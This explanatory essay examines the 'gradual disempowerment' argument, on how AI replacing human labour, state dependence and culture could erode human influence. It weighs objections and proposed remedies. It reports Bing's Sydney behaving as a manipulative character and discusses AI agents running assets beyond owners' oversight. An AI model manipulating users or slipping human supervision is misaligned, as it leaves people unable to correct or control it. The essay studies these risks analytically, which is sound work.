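*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power, as long as companies, officials and ordinary people keep choosing AI because it is cheaper or better.

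### The argument, step by step

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that modern economies, states and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also run on human work and thought, so they would break down if they neglected people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, but it is hard to notice because nobody has seen a society without it.

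In the United States, payments for labor have made up about 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. People earn money by working, and companies compete to sell them things. Earlier machines did narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people did the rest. Someone using a calculator, for example, still has to decide what to calculate. AI can increasingly make that decision too, so displaced workers may have no other kind of work to move into.

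Companies that insist on human approval for every decision may lose to faster rivals. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for human workers, but not for software. The shift away from human workers can begin before AI can do their jobs. If students and employers expect AI to do a job in ten years, fewer people will train for it, which will give companies even more reason to automate it.

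States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even dictators depend on police who are willing to follow orders, so they can't treat those officers' families too badly. A state that taxes AI companies and uses machines as police could function without most people's cooperation. Better surveillance could also help it stop protests before they grow.

Culture here includes beliefs and customs as well as art. Harmful customs have often spread, but customs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AI systems can already write stories, recommend them and discuss them with readers, so ideas may one day spread with little human help.

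Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies can influence the state that is supposed to protect workers and the voters who are supposed to control the state. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape laws and public opinion, and AI companies could do the same. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. If jobs disappear and the state pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the government when it no longer needs their taxes.

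The argument ends with people losing influence they can't regain. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but AI makes nearly all the important decisions. They compare this to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment is plainly harmful in the sense used here. Relative disempowerment reduces people's freedom but might improve their health and income, so its overall effect on their welfare is uncertain.

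All this assumes that AI keeps improving until it can do nearly everything people do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that many gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped short of that point, people doing the remaining work might gain bargaining power.

### A fall in k

In the earlier model's terms, AI can lower feedback strength (k) by replacing workers, so that an organization loses less if they leave, and by making strikes and revolts easier to defeat.

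A state has several ties to its citizens, and we can add up what each contributes to k. The numbers below are invented. In the earlier example, a harmful trait spread if k was below 0.75.

| Situation | Work and taxes | Soldiers and officials who may refuse orders | Votes | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| AI replaces most work and taxes | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The same, with stronger elections | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
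| AI replaces most work and taxes, and the other ties weaken by a third | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

Stronger elections can make up for the loss of taxes if the ties are independent, but much larger changes are needed if they weaken together, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. Much of the dispute about gradual disempowerment is over which case is closer to the truth.

The model predicts that some workers may gain bargaining power before they lose it. Suppose a job has ten equally long steps and AI learns to do nine of them. The person who does the tenth can now complete ten times as many jobs, so the employer loses more if that person quits. Once AI learns the tenth step, the employer loses nothing if that person quits. In a simplified economic model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages likewise grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising pay is therefore weak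 evidence that an occupation is safe.

Citizens of democracies should keep their protection longer than workers do, because people can vote whether or not they are useful. If the theory is right, harm should appear first in states without free elections, where people's main protections were their usefulness and the threat of revolt.

Consumers keep their influence as long as they have money, but only over companies that sell to them. A supermarket would still have to please its shoppers, while a company that builds computers for other AI companies would have no need to please consumers. People without wages or savings would lose this influence entirely.

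Owners don't need jobs, so they should gain at first. But they could lose control of the agents managing their assets, or courts and police could stop protecting their property.

### Income from AI and income from oil

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare states that depend on revenue from AI with states that depend on revenue from oil. They argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in money or affect who holds power. Governments with enough oil have less reason to build schools, since better-educated citizens would add little to their revenue. AI could have the same effect if a few companies earned most of the income and paid most of the taxes. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI, because oil states still need people to run the ministries and the wells, and their rulers have a reason to develop other industries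 before the oil runs out.

The statistical evidence that oil keeps dictators in power is mixed, and oil states treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014, each country received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources and was ruled by a single autocrat. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109.

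*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, says most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but Oman's record doesn't fit that description. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which pushed some rulers to share their oil money. In the model's terms, neither ruler needed much work from his people, but the Omanis' ability to rebel kept k higher. Drago and Laine doubt that the ability to rebel would protect people from a state with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and use cheap drones against rebels.

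Norway is the most encouraging case. It had a stable democracy and honest officials before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. Many rich democracies have similar institutions and might handle income from AI equally well. But oil provides only about 30 percent of the Norwegian state's revenue, so the government still needs its people to work and pay taxes. Norway's success therefore doesn't show what a democracy would do if it needed hardly anyone to do either.

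### Whether people would keep their property

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, raises the most detailed objections. It argues that if AI systems earn no wages, the income they produce goes to their owners, who are people. If they do earn wages, those wages would fall toward the cost of running a copy, because copies are cheap to make, and governments could tax whatever was left.

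Redistribution might also be easy to afford. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. AI then triples output to 300, all of which goes to owners. A 30 percent tax would raise 90, which is 1.5 times the wages that workers lost.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge uses the example of England's landed families to argue that owning property won't keep people from losing power. They owned much of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began, but factories earned higher returns than land and could expand faster, so industrialists soon overtook them.

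This could happen again. Suppose existing assets are worth 90 and grow by 5 percent a year, while new AI businesses are worth 10 and grow by 30 percent. The owners of the existing assets start with 90 percent of all wealth, but hold about 52 percent after ten years and 11 percent after twenty. By then their assets have grown to more than two and a half times their original value, so they might not notice their smaller share until they tried to outbid someone.

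But the industrialists were people too, and a landowner could buy shares in a railway. The example is good evidence that property doesn't guarantee influence. It better supports the fear that a few people will hold most of the power than the fear that nobody will.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also treats concentrated power as the more likely danger. A few dozen people might control the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems were honest, they would warn these people that further competition would cost them control, and a group that small could probably agree to stop. It also describes a world in which everyone loses power even though AI does roughly what its developers intend, but rates this outcome about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

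This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity will lose power, but it is much less reassuring for members of organizations. A worker whom nobody needs has no more bargaining power under ten owners than under none, and can only hope that the owners are generous.

### Whether votes and police would protect them

A reader of Kulveit's essay *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* used Belgium as an example to argue that ordinary law would protect people. Even if the reader's labor became worthless, the reader argued, their savings would still pay dividends, and the police would arrest anyone who tried to steal them. The reader added that a government that left unemployed people destitute would lose the next election. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of company to hold AI agents legally responsible, also relies on people keeping the power to vote and regulate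 AI. Governments could then direct money to those who lose their jobs.

History gives this view some support. Men kept the vote when democracies stopped drafting them, and retired people keep their property although they no longer work. But pensioners have relatives who work, and workers expect to grow old, so workers have their own reasons to defend pensions. If nobody's work were needed, those reasons would carry less weight with a government. Societies have also denied property rights to people who couldn't insist on them, such as slaves.

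Belgium's human police might refuse to fire on a crowd that included their relatives, but machines would do what their controllers ordered. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, and might need other AI systems to check the answers. Another reader of Kulveit's essay imagined people repeatedly voting to let AI do more with less supervision, because each time they grew richer and nothing bad happened.

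Voters could benefit from delegating decisions to an AI that understood the law better than any minister and cared about citizens, since it might produce better laws. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* compares human control in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. But voters would need some way to notice bad advice and replace the AI. They also might not get control back after giving it up, unlike a child, who gains it on growing up.

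A slow change also leaves time to correct mistakes, and people could use AI to help. This is a good reason to expect governments to respond to visible harm, such as hunger, but a weaker reason to expect people to stop a gradual loss of their power to make governments respond.

### Whom the economy would serve

If people own the AI companies, their spending should still direct production. Owners want food, houses and holidays, and other companies will compete to provide them. The economy would then serve people even if nobody worked, though it would mainly serve the rich.

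Drago and Laine reply that owners and states want other things as well. A government may want territory, and a billionaire may want to settle Mars. Companies could also trade mostly with one another. A power company might sell electricity to a data center and buy AI services in return, without either needing consumers.

Competition doesn't require AI systems to own any of this. An owner could let agents earn as much as possible without supervision and collect the money later, but only if the agents hand it over when asked. An owner who never checks the accounts, or can no longer understand them, may legally own the company without controlling it.

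Another reader of Kulveit's essay asked why a system that didn't need people would be hostile to them rather than indifferent. The earlier model supports the objection, since competition doesn't favor harm that brings an organization no advantage.

Firms and states that are indifferent to people can still cause deaths if they want the resources those people live on. Suppose a field can grow food worth 10 a year, or hold solar panels worth 50 a year to a data center. The rent will rise toward 50, and a family that can't pay it will lose the field. Under comparative advantage, people can gain from trading with partners who are better at everything, but their earnings may still not buy enough to eat. Harm is therefore most likely where people use land, energy or water that AI companies could also use, and have neither the wealth nor the legal protection to keep their share.

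### Ideas that spread among machines

Kulveit argues that culture may become dangerous in a way that property and votes can't prevent. Until now, ideas have needed people to remember them and pass them on, which is why cake recipes, for example, are short enough to follow and safe for the cook. He thinks the same dependence on people ended the Xhosa prophecy. If ideas came to spread mainly among AI systems, harm to people would no longer limit their spread.

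His first example is harmless. In May 2024, Google's AI generated advice to put glue in pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. The advice came from an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. After a journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, AI systems cited the article when recommending an eighth of a cup of glue.

Kulveit and colleagues give another case. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, manipulative character named Sydney. Users published their conversations with it, and these later became training data for other models. With a few lines of prompting, people could then get Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to behave in much the same way.

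These cases show that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another, but not that it can thrive against people's wishes. People did much of the spreading, and developers now usually adjust their models to keep Sydney from reappearing. People still influence which ideas survive in AI systems as long as developers decide which models to release and customers decide which to use.

Kulveit worries more about ideas that persuade people to spend their resources on spreading those ideas than about mass self-destruction, which he doesn't think is the most likely outcome. For instance, people might give their wealth to AI systems they see as humanity's rightful successors, or abandon ordinary life for pleasures that a machine provides. This could happen even if everyone kept their property and their vote.

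*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people who fall for such ideas will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who do well. It adds that people have a strong instinct to stay alive, and that if they control most of the money, companies have a reason to sell them AI that is good for them. These protections should work against ideas whose harm is quick and obvious, but they are weaker against ideas that do their damage over decades, especially if AI can produce new versions faster than people learn to resist the old ones.

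Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, calls the loss of control over culture self-concealing, because culture shapes the preferences by which people judge it. Kulveit similarly expects the change to feel fine, because people will have learned to see it as moral progress. No survey could prove this claim wrong, since people's approval would count as a symptom of the lost control. Health, survival and the freedom to leave are better evidence. If people who spend their days with AI companions live as long as others and can easily stop, there is little reason to distrust them when they say they are happy.

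### When competition might preserve good values

Millidge doubts that fierce competition among AI systems would destroy everything people value. Plankton compete for the same sunlight in a fairly uniform ocean, yet many species survive, partly because when one becomes very common, others benefit from specializing against it. Human kindness also evolved under competition. People who cooperated did better than people who fought alone, and values such as honesty made cooperation last.

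AI systems might arrive at similar values under similar conditions. They would need to meet repeatedly, remember who had cheated and gain from working together. They would also need roughly equal power, because a much stronger system could ignore the weaker ones. Even the strongest system might be weaker than all the others combined, in which case they could band together to restrain it.

Some of these conditions may not hold. AI systems could differ enormously in power, and two of them might merge instead of learning to cooperate. Even if the conditions held, cooperation would protect only those who took part in it, just as wolves cooperate with their own pack but eat deer. Millidge suggests connecting human brains directly to computers so that people can take part too. He also recommends making as many AI systems as possible care about people, so that they will unite against any that don't.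 The second proposal would protect people who had nothing to trade, but only if developers could reliably give most AI systems such values.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that human labor will eventually be unable to compete but thinks that human values might still be able to. Parents can hire a guard stronger than themselves to protect their children. Similarly, AI could do the work while people's values determined its purpose. An AI system that cared about people could copy every successful strategy of one that cared only about making paper clips, and differ only in how it used the resources it gained.

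This hope fails if caring about people is a disadvantage. Suppose one group of AI systems grows by 10 percent a year, and a second grows by 9 percent because it spends some of its resources on keeping people safe. If they start out equal, the second group will have 29 percent of the total after a century and 1 percent after five centuries. The disadvantage takes generations to matter at these rates, but an AI economy might grow much faster.

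Carlsmith thinks that rivals who all dislike a wasteful race can often agree to end it. Agreement won't work with systems that want growth for its own sake, because they have nothing to gain by slowing down. He concludes that the best futures probably require someone to stop such systems from arising or becoming powerful. But he also sees a serious danger that an authority strong enough to do that could become a tyranny or halt useful change.

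Hanson thinks weak selection lets human culture decay, and he sees competition among AI systems as a possible cure. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he observes that most people don't want markets to control more of human life but seem more willing to let them control AI. Markets could then eliminate AI customs that worked badly. This would work only if people neither loved nor feared AI too much, since they might protect failing systems from the market if they loved it, or force AI to follow human culture if they feared it.

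One reader objected that the most obvious way for AI culture to become more successful would be to cut people out. Muir's hens did well under strong selection because he rewarded survival, whereas Hanson's markets would reward profit. Profitable AI might serve people well if they were its main customers and owners, but stronger selection would do nothing to protect them if they were neither.

### How far replacement has gone by late 2026

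*Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (EconoTimes, October 2026) reported on an MIT study of more than 20 companies, which found employees moving into supervisory roles. A company that needs supervisors still depends on people, and a supervisor can object to what an AI agent does. But if one supervisor can oversee agents doing the work of several former colleagues, the company needs fewer people, and a supervisor who approves everything without reading it adds little protection. The article presents a wider loss of human influence as a possible future, not a measured result.

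In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) considers whether AI will hollow out jobs, gradually change them or create new ones, and thinks all three could happen at once. Employment figures may therefore miss an important change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, points out that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the people in those teams let AI steer them away from their own values, human influence could shrink while employment stayed high.

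AI agents have also begun to make decisions about staff. Andon Labs' café and shop show that firms can delegate these decisions to AI, but both are unprofitable, so they don't show that doing so is profitable.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes growing pressure to replace people in the armed forces with AI. Commanders who compare human operators with AI will find AI faster and possibly cheaper. As machines take over more of an operation, people will also find it harder to understand and supervise. This argument describes an incentive and doesn't measure how many soldiers or officers AI has already replaced.

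Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures of lost influence, such as how much money AI systems spend without supervision, how many major company decisions they make and how large a role they have in courts and police forces. Drago and Laine would look at where governments get their money. Taxes on companies provided 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provided about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. A large shift from taxes on wages to taxes on AI companies would be better evidence for their theory than mass layoffs, because laid-off workers may find other jobs and keep paying taxes.

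### Remedies for each tie

To keep people useful as workers, Drago and Laine recommend developing technology that increases what people can do instead of replacing them. This would keep k high without relying on generosity, but only while a person working with AI did better than AI alone. After that, governments could require human approval for important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues regard such rules as stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

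*Position* proposes a tax on the tokens that AI systems process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose their reason to look after citizens. The tax could support people who lost their jobs, but it wouldn't make the state depend on its citizens again, because the money wouldn't come from ordinary people. In that respect it would resemble the royalties that Colombian mayors spent less well than local taxes. Giving citizens shares in AI companies and taxing their dividends would do more to restore that dependence, since people would see what the government took from them, though they still couldn't threaten to stop working.

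Wide ownership would also preserve people's influence as consumers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest higher taxes on large AI revenues and limits on what AI systems may own. These measures would keep money in human hands, though someone would still have to prevent AI agents from controlling assets through people who own them only on paper.

For armies, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recommends that each country insist that humans control its rivals' weapons. People can disobey a disastrous order or distrust a machine. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Soldiers who can refuse orders also protect their fellow citizens from their own government. An agreement to keep humans in control would be hard to enforce, because an inspector can count missiles more easily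 than he can tell whether a drone's operator can actually stop it.

Kulveit and colleagues propose strengthening votes through faster and more representative democratic procedures, and through AI delegates that argue for each person's interests. A delegate could read a thousand-page law and explain how it would affect a particular family. But if one company supplied everyone's delegate, it could influence every voter at once. Stronger votes also help little if people have already adopted ideas that harm them.

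Sahoo's remedies address culture. An index would track how much people still create, select and discuss what others read and watch, and how varied AI's own output is. If any of these four measures fell too far within a year, regulators would have to investigate. Citizens chosen by lot would set binding rules for AI in culture, and companies would need permission before releasing a new kind of product.

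Advance permission could prevent harm that people might later fail to recognize, but it would also give officials power over what people read and hear. The index has a different weakness, because an idea that people create, select and discuss themselves can still be harmful. The Xhosa prophecy would have scored perfectly on all three measures.

Nearly all these remedies cost money or slow a country down, so a country that adopted them alone might fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the strongest economies could end up being those whose people have the least power. They therefore think effective limits on AI require international coordination, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.
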